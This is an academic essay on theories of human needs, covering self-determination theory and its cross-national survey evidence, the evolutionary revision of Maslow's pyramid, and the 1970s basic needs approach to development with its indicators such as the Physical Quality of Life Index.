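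*Basic psychological need theory* (Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens, 2020) describes three needs. Autonomy is the experience of acting willingly, competence is the experience of being effective, and relatedness is the experience of warmth and of mattering to other people. They don't have to be met in any particular order. The theory also distinguishes an unmet need from a frustrated one, which does more damage. A man who knows nobody in a new town has an unmet need for relatedness, but if his colleagues shun him, they frustrate that need.

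Autonomy in this sense means endorsing what one does, rather than being independent of others. A daughter who follows her parents' wishes is autonomous if she shares their values, but not if she obeys out of guilt. This somewhat weakens the relativist's complaint that autonomy is a Western preference. It also makes the need easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy, since a thorough enough upbringing could lead the daughter to endorse almost anything.

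Vansteenkiste and colleagues list nine criteria for adding a need to the three. Five are basic. The need must be psychological rather than physical, distinct from the other needs, and part of evolved human nature. It must be essential, so that people grow when they satisfy it and become ill or troubled when it is frustrated. It must also apply to everybody, including people who do not particularly value it. The other four criteria follow from these. The need should affect many areas of life, show up in recognizable experiences, direct people's behavior, and help explain why some circumstances are better for people than others.

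Maslow's need for safety fails the test of distinctness. Vansteenkiste and colleagues argue that people typically crave security when somebody has controlled, neglected or overburdened them, so the craving comes from frustration of the three real needs. They treat the desire for power in a similar way. Their account of security is plausible for someone who clings to a dull job, but much less so for a family under shellfire. Because the theory deals only with psychological needs, it could leave the family's physical danger to another theory, but then its list would not cover everything people need.

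Self-determination theory's list of three basic needs, autonomy, competence and relatedness, is not the only one. The review *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment* mentions a model that keeps autonomy, mastery and affiliation but adds meaning and time to recover from work. Researchers in self-determination theory have also examined novelty, morality and doing good to others as possible additions. Most of the lists include something like the original three needs but differ on what else to include.

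### Evidence from Europe

The broadest European test is *Needs and Well-Being Across Europe* (Martela, Lehmus-Sun and colleagues, 2022), which uses answers that 48,550 people in 27 countries gave to the European Social Survey in 2012 and 2013. Nine questions, such as "Are you free to decide how to live your life?" for autonomy, covered the three needs. In every country, people whose needs were better met were happier, more satisfied with life and more likely to find what they did worthwhile, and they had fewer symptoms of depression.

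Across all countries combined, need satisfaction had a correlation of 0.53 with happiness, compared with 0.22 for household income. Martela and colleagues then estimated need satisfaction and happiness as underlying traits and controlled for income, age, gender, religiousness and perceived place in society. The standardized coefficient for need satisfaction rose to 0.86, while the coefficient for income was 0.02. Income may still matter a good deal, because the analysis is consistent with money making people happier mainly by giving them more freedom, competence and company. If so, controlling for those needs hides most of income's effect.

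The questions were crude, though. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer questions that should belong together, was 0.36 for autonomy, 0.47 for competence and 0.54 for relatedness. Researchers usually want about 0.7 or higher. Martela and colleagues mostly combined the three needs into a single score, which was more reliable. When they entered the needs separately in one model, either the calculation failed or the model fitted badly, so the study provides little evidence of how much each need matters once the other two are accounted for.

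Some questions about needs also closely resemble questions about well-being. One item for competence was "Do you feel accomplishment from what you do?", and the measure of meaning was whether people felt that what they did was valuable and worthwhile. Anyone who says yes to one will probably say yes to the other. The World Poll has the same overlap. According to *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries*, Gallup's own index of positive experiences includes being treated with respect and learning something interesting, along with smiling and enjoyment, while Tay and Diener counted respect and mastery as needs.

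Happiness may help people to meet their needs, too. Cheerful people make friends more easily and may feel more capable, while a depressed person may stop seeing friends and come to feel useless. A survey that questions people only once cannot show whether happiness or need fulfilment came first, as Martela and colleagues acknowledge.

### Do the questions mean the same thing everywhere?

Two people in different countries could be equally lonely, and yet one might rate their friendships 7 and the other 5, because people where the second one lives avoid high numbers. Or a translator might have picked a stronger word for "free". A questionnaire has measurement invariance if such differences do not distort it, so that a given answer reflects the same thing in each group. Researchers usually check for this in stages:

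- *Configural* invariance means that the questions fall into the same groups everywhere, for example that the questions about competence go together in both Poland and Portugal.
- *Metric* invariance means that a question is equally closely tied to the underlying need everywhere. Researchers need this to compare how strongly a need is related to well-being.
- *Scalar* invariance means that people with the same level of the need give the same answer on average. Without it, nobody can say that one country's average is really higher than another's.

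In the European data, metric invariance held reasonably well but scalar invariance did not. Martela and colleagues therefore used the alignment method to look for the adjustments that make the questions as comparable as possible across countries. These adjustments are only approximate, but the study's main claim, that needs and well-being are associated in each country, depends much less on scalar invariance than a ranking of countries would.

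Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2025), in *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, tested the most widely used questionnaire on the three needs with 76,597 people in 32 countries and 22 languages. The questionnaire measures satisfaction and frustration separately for each need, giving six factors. All six appeared across countries, languages, genders and sexual orientations, with what the researchers call "partial-to-strong" invariance. The data came from the International Sex Survey, and people willing to answer a survey about sex may not be typical of their countries.

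This helps researchers study the three needs internationally, but it is not evidence that the needs are universal. A well-translated questionnaire about the desire to be rich might pass the same checks without showing that everyone needs to be rich.

### Following people over time

The Global Flourishing Study should help researchers distinguish cause from effect, because it surveys the same people every year. Its first wave, conducted mostly in 2023, included 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories on six continents. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study* that three waves are complete and a fourth is under way.

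*Personality, Basic Psychological Needs, and Well-Being Across 22 Countries*, a preprint, tests the needs of self-determination theory with two waves of data. People whose needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were better satisfied in the first wave reported higher well-being in the second, even after controlling for earlier well-being. This makes it harder to argue that need satisfaction and well-being are linked only because happy people feel free and capable. It does not rule out a third cause, such as an illness that first isolates people and later makes them miserable. Very short personality questionnaires gave unstable results, according to the preprint, and most of the study's other measures are also short, often a single question.

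VanderWeele and colleagues plan a stronger design for the third wave, which will test whether a change between the first two waves predicts how people are doing in the third. If people who became lonelier in the first year are worse off by the third wave, after allowing for how they started, loneliness is more likely to be a cause. An experiment would give stronger evidence, but researchers can't randomly assign people to be lonely for a year.

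The Global Flourishing Study has found that many patterns in well-being differ between countries. In their 2025 paper of the same name, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues combined 12 questions on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security into one score from 0 to 10. Married people usually score higher than single people, but they score lower in India and Tanzania. Scores mostly rise with education, but they fall in Australia and Hong Kong. Zambelli, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, found that most links between the 12 answers were positive, but their strength varied considerably between countries.

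Marriage is a satisfier, one of several ways to meet a need for companionship, so we should expect its effects to vary even if the need is universal. A place where loneliness was harmless would be a bigger problem for theories of universal need, but so far nobody has found one. However, the study includes no low-income countries, so it leaves out the people for whom Maslow's claims about hunger matter most.

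### Getting used to going without

Kenyans averaged 7.28 on the flourishing score and Swedes 7.10, yet Kenya compared worst with the other countries in areas that included housing, employment and financial well-being. Perhaps Kenyans have stronger relationships and a clearer sense of purpose, which make up for these disadvantages. Or perhaps Kenyans and Swedes use the scale differently, in which case the comparison means little. *Patterns of National Flourishing* (2026), which groups countries by nine measures, including autonomy, competence and relatedness, also finds several middle-income countries doing better than some rich ones.

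A third possibility is that people adapt to deprivation. Somebody who has always lived in a crowded house with no running water may not think of it when asked how life is going. In that case surveys will underestimate the harm of deprivation, especially for people who have lived with it longest. Adaptation can also be resilience. In the United States and Argentina, people whose families had struggled financially tended to report more meaning in adult life, according to VanderWeele and colleagues. Researchers cannot tell from a rating out of ten whether a person has overcome hardship or stopped expecting anything better.

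Asking people what they value does not show whether their needs are met. Pawsey and colleagues measured love and belonging partly by how important people said their family and friends were. But a widower with no friends left may call friendship very important, while a sociable teenager may never have thought about it.

### A predictor is not yet a need

Attending religious services is one of the most consistent predictors of flourishing in the Global Flourishing Study. The average score rises from 6.86 among people who never attend to 7.67 among those who attend more than once a week. VanderWeele and colleagues think attendance probably contributes to flourishing. But few people would call it a universal need, because millions who never attend live good lives. They may find company and a sense of purpose elsewhere.

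A correlation shows only that people with more of something tend to do better, not that they come to serious harm without it. In Tay and Diener's data, 82 percent of the people who had met none of the six needs rated their lives 5 or lower, so the other 18 percent rated them 6 or higher. Either those people did not need the six things, or a person can be seriously harmed and still rate their life fairly well. The second explanation is more believable, since a yes-or-no score is crude and nobody thrives without food. If so, life ratings do not measure harm, and it has to be measured in some other way.

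It is also a mistake to conclude that something is not a need because it fails to predict life satisfaction. Oxygen explains none of the variation in life satisfaction because all survey respondents have it. Similarly, in a country where almost nobody goes hungry, access to food will predict very little of the variation, even though people need it just as much.

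## The evolutionary revision of the hierarchy

Evolutionary psychologists ask what problem each motive helped people's ancestors solve, rather than surveying well-being. Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010) used this question to redraw Maslow's hierarchy in *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*. They kept most of it but removed self-actualization and put finding a partner, keeping one and raising children at the top.

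### Three ways to explain a motive

Kenrick and colleagues think Maslow mixed different kinds of explanation. For example, the question of why a mother nurses her baby can be answered correctly in three ways. First, nursing makes the baby more likely to survive, which is the evolved function of nursing. Second, pregnancy and childbirth changed her hormones, which explains why she can nurse now and could not at the age of ten. Third, the baby has just started to suckle, which triggers the release of milk. Each kind of explanation puts motives in a different order.

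Functionally, survival comes before reproduction because people have to stay alive to have children. Hunger and fear keep people alive, friends share food in bad times, and status brings favors. All of this supports mating and parenting, which pass on genes. This order describes which motives support others, and a person may want things in quite a different order.

Kenrick and colleagues base their account of the order in which motives appear during a life on life-history theory, the branch of biology that studies how animals divide limited energy between growth, survival and reproduction. One species of tenrec, a small mammal from Madagascar, reaches sexual maturity 40 days after birth, while elephants take about a hundred times as long. Humans also mature slowly, and their motives develop in stages. Babies want food, and older children want friends and then their friends' respect. People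 start looking for a partner after puberty, and become concerned with keeping one only after they have found one. Maslow had put sexual desire at the bottom of his hierarchy with hunger, although it appears more than a decade later.

A person's active motive depends on what is happening at the moment. A woman having lunch with her boss will forget both the food and her career if she sees a scorpion on her leg, but an ant would hardly distract her from the offer of a promotion. Replying to critics in *Pyramid Power*, Schaller, Neuberg and colleagues (2010) still expect a default order in which immediate bodily needs typically come first. This order is close to Maslow's prepotency, but they infer it from evolutionary logic and report no new test of it.

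### The seven motives

The redrawn pyramid follows the order in which motives develop:

| Motive, from the bottom up | Example of a trigger | Where Maslow had put it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate physiological needs | The smell of cooking | Physiological needs |
| Self-protection | Darkness, or an angry stranger | Safety |
| Affiliation | Somebody returning a favor | Love |
| Status and esteem | A lack of respect from others | Esteem |
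| Mate acquisition | An attractive person flirting | Physiological needs and love |
| Mate retention | A partner flirting with somebody else | Love |
| Parenting | A child's smile or cry | Love |

Kenrick and colleagues split up Maslow's love needs because people treat friends, partners and children differently. Parents expect to give their children far more than they get back, but the same imbalance could end a friendship.

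The revised pyramid shows the motives overlapping, whereas the familiar one stacks them in separate layers. Human parents have to keep eating, avoiding danger and getting on with their neighbors while they raise their children, so the earlier motives remain, and a threat or an opportunity can activate them. In contrast, a salmon typically breeds once, spends all its energy on it and dies, so reproduction replaces self-care. The overlapping arrangement is closer than the layered pyramid to Maslow's own view.

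### Why self-actualization lost its place

Schaller and colleagues set two conditions for including a motive. It must have had a clear link to reproductive success over a substantial part of human evolution, and there must be a strong case that it is relevant to everybody. They argue that self-actualization fails both because the concept is too vague to connect with reproduction and may appeal mainly to people in modern, individualistic Western societies.

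Kenrick and colleagues accept that many people want to fulfil their potential, and suggest two explanations. The wish may be a by-product of other abilities, since people who can set goals and imagine themselves as different will think about what they could become. Or it may have evolved because it led to status and partners, in which case the revised hierarchy already includes its function.

Kenrick and colleagues illustrate the link between creativity and status with Picasso, Duke Ellington and Pablo Neruda, who all turned their artistic talent into fame, money and romantic opportunities. They also cite research in which men were more likely to display their creativity when they were thinking about mating.

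A bookkeeper who paints every evening and never shows anyone the results doesn't seem to be after status. But Kenrick and colleagues point out that people can have a motive without knowing what it evolved for. Birds migrate when the days get shorter without knowing that they will find more food elsewhere. If creative people in earlier generations gained status on average, the enjoyment of making things could have spread, and the bookkeeper could have inherited it.

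This is possible, but three famous men are poor evidence for it, because the list leaves out everyone who worked just as hard and stayed poor and unknown. The theory is also hard to refute, because if researchers found that art did nothing for people's status, Kenrick and colleagues could still call art a by-product. They acknowledge that much of their proposal is speculative.

The journal published four commentaries alongside the article. Ackerman and Bargh (2010), in *The Purpose-Driven Life*, praised how the three levels of explanation complement each other. Peterson and Park (2010), in *What Happened to Self-Actualization?*, called the revision overdue but thought it premature to reduce self-actualization to status and reproduction. Kenrick and colleagues partly support this objection by allowing that a general urge to master problems might help people find food, stay safe and make friends.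 If so, the urge should appear very early in life and be distinct from the desire for status. A toddler struggling to stack blocks is hardly competing for rank, and the bookkeeper's motive for painting may be closer to the toddler's than to Picasso's.

### Are humans different?

Kesebir, Graham and Oishi (2010), in *A Theory of Human Needs Should Be Human-Centered, Not Animal-Centered*, welcomed the evolutionary approach but complained that the revised hierarchy was "mammalcentric" and missed the human uniqueness that Maslow wanted to capture. They thought a theory of culture–gene coevolution, in which culture and genes shape each other, was more promising.

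Schaller and colleagues agree that only humans want fancy cars or more publications than the colleague down the hall, but they argue that such goals all serve the same small set of motives. They treat the search for meaning similarly. Small children try to work out when their mother will give them a cookie, and teenagers try to understand dating. Because making sense of the world helps people meet all their needs, Schaller and colleagues do not give it a separate level in the hierarchy.

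That is a sensible way to list distinct motives, but it would be strange to list what people need in the same way. If people cannot meet any of their needs without understanding the world around them, understanding belongs on a list of needs more than most things do.

### The puzzle of parenthood

Lyubomirsky and Boehm (2010), in *Human Motives, Happiness, and the Puzzle of Parenthood*, argued that fulfilling a fundamental motive makes people happy, and that this happiness spurs them to fulfil more. Parenthood was the conspicuous exception. In *Why Don’t Kids Make Us Happy?* (2010), Lyubomirsky cited a study in which working women recalled the previous day in detail and rated looking after their children as only slightly more pleasant than commuting.

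Schaller and colleagues see no paradox. They reply that people don't much enjoy peeling potatoes either, but take pleasure in satisfying their hunger. Parents are similarly rewarded when their child makes progress, for example by bringing home a very good report card. Kenrick and Krems (2018), in *Well-Being, Self-Actualization, and Fundamental Motives*, likewise treat feelings of well-being as signals of progress toward adaptive goals. This explains why a day of childcare can be tedious, but the reply does not specify how much happiness parents should feel over the roughly twenty years it takes to raise a child.

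Later findings about parents were more positive. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Parents Are Happier People*, studies in the United States and Canada found that parents were happier while caring for their children than during other daily activities. Lyubomirsky, who worked on these studies, stressed that they did not show that parenting makes people happy. The influence may partly run the other way, since *Happiness begets children* (2016) found that people with higher well-being were more likely to have children later, especially if they had none already.

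Kenrick and colleagues put parenting at the top of their pyramid because of its role in reproduction, so they could keep it there even if parents turned out to be no happier than other people. This means the top of their pyramid, unlike Maslow's, is not necessarily where people are best off.

### What people report about their motives

In *Individual Perceptions of Self-Actualization*, Krems, Kenrick and Neel (2017) examined what people think they are doing when they pursue their full potential. More than 1,200 people took part, according to Big Think. Participants described what they would be doing if they were self-actualizing, then rated how far their answers reflected each of the fundamental motives.

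*Family Matters* (Ko, Pick and colleagues, 2020) reports results from 565 participants. Status ranked highest for self-actualization, while finding a partner seemed largely irrelevant to it. When participants instead described a life of maximum pleasure, they rated finding a partner about as highly as keeping one or caring for family.

These answers fit the idea that self-actualization is connected with status, but not that it is connected with mating. They are weak evidence on both points, because Kenrick and colleagues' claim concerned functions that people may be unaware of. Participants also had to describe self-actualization using the motives on the researchers' list, so their ratings could not show that it was a separate motive.

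Ko and colleagues also surveyed 7,296 people in 27 countries, with an average age of 24. Participants rated statements such as "Caring for family members is important to me" and "I am interested in finding a new romantic/sexual partner." In every country, they scored higher on family care than on mate seeking. The gap between the two averages was large:

| Comparison with mate seeking | Sample | Gap, in standard deviations |
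|---|---|---|
| Caring for family | 27 countries | 1.62 |
| Caring for one's own children | Parents in the 27 countries | 1.67 |
| Caring for family | 497 American students | 1.52 |
| Caring for family | Single people, several samples combined | 1.03 |

The figures for the 27 countries include the corrections that Ko, Pick and colleagues made in *Corrigendum* (2021) after finding coding errors in the Spanish data.

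The survey is better evidence that people everywhere value their families than that mate seeking is a weak motive, because the statement about family is about what matters to a person, while the statement about partners is about what they are looking for now. A happily married man may have no interest in finding a new partner because he already has one. Ko and colleagues similarly say that people can "check off" mate seeking but have to go on caring for their families. Single people also put family well ahead, which partly answers the objection. A follow-up, *Family still matters*, extended the research to 42 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. The questionnaire in *Family Matters* covers social motives and leaves out hunger, so it cannot show whether bodily needs come first.

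In another sample of 263 people, those more motivated to care for family were somewhat more satisfied with life (a correlation of 0.22), and those more motivated to find a partner were somewhat less satisfied (−0.22). Kenrick said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Caring for Loved Ones the Top Priority for People Worldwide* that people may expect to be happy with many sexual partners, "but really they are happiest taking care of the people they already have." The correlations are too small to support such a confident statement, and they do not show what causes what. Ko and colleagues themselves suggest that people who want a partner may be unhappy because they are lonely.

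### From an evolved motive to a need

It is tempting to go from what a motive evolved for to what people need:

1. In the past, people who pursued a certain thing left more descendants.
2. People today have therefore inherited a motive to pursue it.
3. People today therefore need it.

An evolved motive is not necessarily a need, because something can help genes to spread without protecting anyone from harm. Kenrick and colleagues cite research in which men who were thinking about status or mating said they were more inclined to respond to an insult with direct aggression. Perhaps men who hit back once gained standing and had more children, but it would be odd to conclude that an insulted man *needs* to hit somebody. People can also need things that have no evolved function of their own. Humans did not evolve a motive to read, yet someone who cannot read may be badly harmed in a society that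 relies on written documents.

The bookkeeper's case has the same problem. Suppose that painting evolved as a way to gain status, and that arthritis forces her to give it up just as her firm names her employee of the year. If painting's evolved function determined what she needs, the award would make up for the loss, but it probably wouldn't. To find out whether she has suffered serious harm, we would have to look at how her life goes without painting, because the evolutionary history of the motive cannot settle the question.

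Evolution can still provide evidence about needs. If a motive is part of human nature, people in every culture are likely to have it, and frustrating it may well harm them. Kenrick and colleagues cite findings that social rejection activates some of the same brain circuits as physical pain, which is a reason to suspect that isolation is harmful. For self-determination theorists, an evolved motive counts as a need only if frustrating it does harm.

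Kenrick and colleagues have no such requirement, and they admit to using "needs, motives, and goals" somewhat loosely. Their theory is about motives. Turning it into a list of goods would require the premise that whatever helped people's ancestors to reproduce also keeps people today from serious harm. That is true of food and usually of company, but not of revenge, and many people live well without children. Schaller and colleagues do not rely on this premise. They write that from an evolutionary perspective "people do not matter, per se", because people are essentially vehicles for their genes.

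## The basic needs approach: a guaranteed minimum as the aim of development

In the 1970s a group of development economists asked how much food, water, schooling and health care everyone should have at minimum, rather than what people are driven to pursue. Under the basic needs approach, a government sets the level at which each need counts as met and tries to bring everyone up to that threshold within about twenty years. What people have above the threshold matters much less. If average income doubles but the poorest fifth are as hungry as before, the government has failed by this standard.

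### Why growth disappointed

*First Things First* (Streeten, Burki and colleagues, 1981) calls post-war growth a spectacular success. Between 1950 and 1975, income per person in developing countries other than China grew by 3 percent a year. Life expectancy rose from 42 years in 1950 to nearly 60 in 1980. Yet about 750 million people, nearly a third of the developing world, still lived below a poverty line based on the cost of an adequate diet.

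Some planners in the 1950s expected growth to reach the poor through jobs and higher wages, and others expected governments to tax the rich and spend the money on services. A third group thought the poor would have to wait while the country built up its industry. None of these views held up everywhere. Factories used labor-saving machines from rich countries and created few jobs, and many politicians had close ties to the people who were already gaining most. Making the poor wait also proved unnecessary, because small farmers saved at least as large a share of their income as big landowners and grew more per acre.

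Economists then tried other targets. From 1969 the International Labour Organization (ILO) sent missions to Colombia, Kenya and other countries to look for ways to create jobs, and found that low earnings were a bigger problem than unemployment. The very poor had to work to survive, but even long hours as street traders or garbage collectors earned them too little. In 1974 a team from the World Bank and a research institute in Sussex proposed redistributing part of each year's growth. But in one simulation, investing 2 percent of national income in the poor every year for 25 years left the poorest 40 percent consuming only 23 percent more after 40 years than they otherwise would have.

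### From Bariloche to the World Bank

Scholars at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina were early advocates of the basic needs approach. They built a "world model" in response to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report warning that the planet could not sustain continued growth, and argued that the main obstacles to development were social and political. The Overseas Development Institute counts their book, *Catastrophe or New Society?* (1976), among the most influential early statements of the approach.

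The ILO's World Employment Conference met in Geneva from 4 to 17 June 1976, and the ILO's *Employment, growth and basic needs* (1978) includes the declaration it adopted. Every delegation had members from government, employers and workers. The delegates agreed on a minimum for each household that covered adequate food, shelter and clothing, some equipment and furniture, and public services including safe drinking water, sanitation, transport, health care and education. They also wanted people to take part in the decisions that affected them. They counted freely chosen work as a need because it pays for other things and gives people self-respect.

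In *A Philosophy of Need*, Reader credits Dharam Ghai and others at the ILO with developing the approach in the 1970s, and a World Bank group with taking it further. Robert McNamara, the Bank's president, supported the group's work from 1978 to 1980. Paul Streeten coordinated it, and Frances Stewart, Norman Hicks, Shahid Javed Burki and Mahbub ul Haq worked with him on *First Things First*.

### Why not just raise incomes?

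Streeten and colleagues agreed that the poor had to earn more, but didn't think money would be enough. A family can't buy clean water if its village has no supply. Women and children often get less than their share of the food, so a household above the poverty line may include a malnourished girl. Many of the poorest people are old, sick, disabled or orphaned, and have no earnings to raise. Some ways of earning more leave people worse fed, as when farmers keep dairy cows on land that used to grow maize, a cheaper and more nutritious food.

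The Overseas Development Institute points out that a basic needs policy is only a minimum income, at least for material needs, unless the government influences what people buy and what is on sale. That minimum would have to be fairly high, because people spend part of any increase in income on things other than basic needs.

Streeten and colleagues thought a government that aimed directly at hunger, disease and illiteracy could overcome them at a much lower average income than one that relied on general growth. Their favorite example was Sri Lanka, where life expectancy had reached 69 years although income was only $200 per person in 1977. The argument depends on targeted programs wasting less than general growth does. They admitted that these programs could waste as much or more, and that most services failed to reach the poorest 20 percent.

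Shifting 2 to 3 percent of the world's income each year would have ended poverty by 2000. But three quarters of the world's poor lived in very poor countries, which would have needed about 15 percent of their own national income to do this alone. The plan therefore relied heavily on foreign aid.

Streeten and colleagues pointed out that a well-run prison can supply food, shelter and medical care, and argued that people also have nonmaterial needs, such as self-determination and a sense of purpose. They offered much less guidance on how to measure these needs.

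### Measuring the minimum

They suggested a short list of indicators:

| Basic need | Suggested indicators |
|---|---|
| Health | Life expectancy at birth |
| Education | Literacy; share of children enrolled in primary school |
| Food | Calories available per person, or as a share of requirements |
| Water | Infant mortality; share of people with access to drinkable water |
| Sanitation | Infant mortality; share of people with access to sanitation |
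| Housing | None they thought satisfactory |

Advocates of the basic needs approach preferred to measure results rather than inputs. If a country has plenty of doctors but they all treat the rich in the capital, its infant mortality rate will still reflect the deaths of babies elsewhere. Results also reflect distribution in a way that average income does not, since one millionaire can raise the average but literacy rises only when more people can read.

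Morris David Morris combined three such results into the Physical Quality of Life Index (PQLI) at the Overseas Development Council in Washington. Steckel, in *Physical Quality of Life Index*, explains that each is put on a scale from 0 to 100, with end points chosen to cover the range of historical experience. Life expectancy at age one runs from 38 to 77 years, and infant mortality from 229 deaths per 1,000 births down to 7. The formulas are:

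- Life expectancy index = (life expectancy at age one − 38) ÷ 0.39
- Infant mortality index = (229 − deaths per 1,000 births) ÷ 2.22
- Literacy index = percentage of people who can read and write

The PQLI is the plain average of the three. Sumanasekera, in *Measuring the Regional Variation of the Quality of Life in Sri Lanka*, worked it out for 1971:

| | Male figure | Male index | Female figure | Female index |
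|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at age one | 66.39 years | 72.8 | 68.74 years | 78.8 |
| Infant mortality per 1,000 | 48.83 | 81.2 | 40.65 | 84.8 |
| Literacy | 85.2% | 85.2 | 70.7% | 70.7 |
| **PQLI** | | **79.7** | | **78.1** |

For men's life expectancy, for instance, (66.39 − 38) ÷ 0.39 = 72.8. Averaging the scores for men and women gives Sri Lanka 78.9, up from 18.6 in 1921. The score rose fastest between 1946 and 1953, during a campaign to eradicate malaria. But scores varied widely within the country. Jaffna, in the north, scored 88, while the plantation district of Nuwara Eliya scored 64, about the same as the whole country in 1953.

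Morris found that income was a poor guide to scores on the index. According to Brown University's *Professor offers fresh approach to measuring condition of world's poor* (1996), Sri Lanka scored 82 in his data and the Indian state of Kerala 68, while the richest oil producers in the Middle East scored in the low 30s.

Nobody could justify the index's weights. Critics complained that it counts health twice, since infant mortality and life expectancy tend to move together. If the two health measures shared half the weight and literacy had the other half, Sri Lankan men would score 81.1 and women 76.3, widening the gap between them from 1.6 points to 4.8. The scores also depend on the choice of scale. Streeten and colleagues note that a life expectancy of 60 scores 57 on a scale from 40 to 75 years but only 33 on a scale from 40 to 100. They thought life expectancy at birth alone would be a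 better measure, though they conceded that a long life can be miserable.

### Does meeting needs first slow growth?

Critics said that spending on clinics and primary schools would take money away from investment in factories, leaving the poor with less in the long run. Streeten and colleagues replied that health and education are also investments. They argued that growth might be slower for a while but would speed up once healthier, better-schooled children started work.

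Hicks tested this with data from 83 economies. The twelve that grew fastest between 1960 and 1977 had started with an average life expectancy of 61 years, compared with 48 for the whole sample. They had also started richer, though, and richer people live longer. So he calculated the life expectancy that each economy's income would predict for 1960 and looked at how far the actual figure differed from it:

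| Group | Yearly growth per person, 1960–77 | Life expectancy in 1960, compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve fastest-growing economies | 5.7% | 5.6 years higher |
| Twelve with the highest life expectancy for their income | 4.0% | 9.1 years higher |
| All 83 economies | 2.4% | No difference |

Literacy shows the same pattern. In the fast-growing countries with literacy data, the literacy rate in 1960 was about 12 percentage points higher than their incomes would predict.

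Hicks's comparison is good evidence that meeting needs does not have to slow growth, but much weaker evidence that it speeds growth up. Five economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Hong Kong, Thailand and Greece) belong to both groups of twelve. The other seven with unusually high life expectancy grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year, almost the same as the full sample. Sri Lanka's life expectancy was 22.5 years higher than predicted, but its economy grew by only 1.9 percent a year. Taiwan and South Korea had also carried out land reform, and growth depends on exports, foreign capital and many other factors that the comparison leaves out.

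Hicks warned that many of the available indicators are averages, which can hide large differences between rich and poor. A country could score well on life expectancy while many of its people remained below the threshold. Moon and Dixon, in *Basic needs and growth-welfare trade-offs*, later examined 104 nations over 25 years and likewise found no evidence that meeting basic needs compromises growth.

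Growth doesn't guarantee that a country will meet basic needs. Brazil grew much faster than average but improved its basic needs indicators more slowly than average. Streeten and colleagues attribute this partly to a pattern of growth that favored consumer durables, which even families on quite low incomes were buying.

### Why the approach faded

Many governments of poorer countries distrusted the approach from the beginning. They were campaigning for a "new international economic order", with better prices for their exports, debt relief and more aid on better terms. According to the Overseas Development Institute, they suspected rich countries of using basic needs to divert attention from these demands, to interfere in their politics and to keep them on outdated technology. CEPAL (1978), the United Nations commission for Latin America, published an article by Sidney Dell whose title, "Basic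 needs or comprehensive development", presented the two as alternatives.

The suspicion was reasonable, since the Overseas Development Institute expected rich countries to find basic needs "a useful bargaining and delaying tactic". But the suspicion probably did more to prevent an international agreement than to stop national basic needs programs. Sri Lanka, Tanzania and China had been running such programs for their own reasons, mostly since before the 1976 conference.

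Other critics objected to what Streeten and colleagues call "count, cost, and deliver", in which officials count the people who lack something, work out what it would cost to supply, and deliver it. Amartya Sen objected that this counts commodities rather than what people can do with them. The criticism is a little unfair to Streeten and colleagues, who listed this method as only one way of carrying out the approach and wanted the poor to help run projects. But the Overseas Development Institute found that supporters couldn't explain how participation would work, apart from "some rather naive references to Chinese experience". The objection to "count, cost, and deliver" mattered a great deal to later theorists but probably much less to finance ministers.

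The debt crisis probably did the most damage to the basic needs approach. McNamara left the World Bank in 1981, and in 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt. Other countries soon had the same problem. The Bank and the International Monetary Fund offered them loans on condition that they cut public spending and opened their markets, a policy known as structural adjustment. Basic needs programs were vulnerable to these cuts. Even if a donor paid for a clinic, running costs such as nurses' wages continued, and these often made up two thirds of a program's total cost.

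Human development, which replaced basic needs as the leading idea in 1990, came too late to have caused the decline of the basic needs approach and was largely the work of the same people. Haq, who had directed policy planning at the World Bank, created the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines measures of income, health and knowledge. He had already suggested in his foreword to *First Things First* that the phrase "basic needs" might have to be dropped, because "the objective, not the word" needed protecting.

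Part of the objective was also lost. Steckel notes that critics soon faulted the new index for taking too little account of inequality. A country can raise its score by making comfortable people richer and healthier, which would not count as progress toward a guaranteed minimum.

### Decent living standards and the energy they take

Climate and energy researchers have since returned to the idea of a minimum, asking how much energy it would take to give everybody a decent life and whether emissions could still be cut. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (2024) traces such estimates back to 1985, when Goldemberg and colleagues argued that developing countries could meet the basic needs of far more people without using more energy.

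One way to estimate how much energy a good quality of life requires is to look at how much is used in countries that have achieved it, but this estimate includes any energy those countries waste. Researchers can instead start from a list of needs, decide what goods and services each person must have, and add up the energy needed to produce and run them. Most recent studies of this kind use the "decent living standards", a list of the material conditions for well-being that Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min published in 2018.

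A 2019 study using these standards estimated 11 to 24 gigajoules per person per year for Brazil, India and South Africa, or about 350 to 760 watts of continuous use. Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues (2020) estimated 13 to 18.4 gigajoules for countries around the world in 2050, assuming very efficient technology.

*The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* points out that these figures are low partly because the list of needs is short. Even a small change to the list can make a visible difference. Someone has to decide, for example, how much hot water is enough. If one researcher allows each person 20 liters a day and another allows 50, heating the water by 40°C takes about 1.2 gigajoules a year in the first case and 3.1 in the second, even if no heat escapes. The difference is about a sixth of the lowest estimate for a person's entire energy use.

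Setting an ordinary poverty line involves the same kind of decision. Economists often price a minimal diet and divide its cost by the share of spending that goes on food. If the diet costs $120 a year and food takes 60 percent of spending, the line is $200. The calories a person needs vary with climate, body weight and activity, and from one day to the next. People also turn down the cheapest nutritious foods because they don't like them, so a line that ignores this will be too low for how people actually eat.

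A threshold can also distort what governments do. Suppose one man has $190 a year and another has $100. With $10 to spend, an official can halve the number of people below the line by giving it all to the first man, although the second is much worse off. Streeten and colleagues mention Sen's remedy, which is to give people more weight the further they fall below the line.

It is still unclear who should set the minimum. Doctors and engineers used to do it, each for their own field, until economists objected that more spending on water means less for schools, so nobody can settle one standard without considering the others. The national poverty lines in *First Things First* differ more than thirtyfold, partly because people want to live at a standard their own society regards as decent. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues allowed for differences in climate and population but not for existing differences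 in wealth, so a Swede and a Kenyan get much the same minimum. This makes it possible to calculate the energy needed to meet the minimum worldwide. But the delegates of 1976 expected each country to raise its minimum as it developed, which would also raise the energy it needs.

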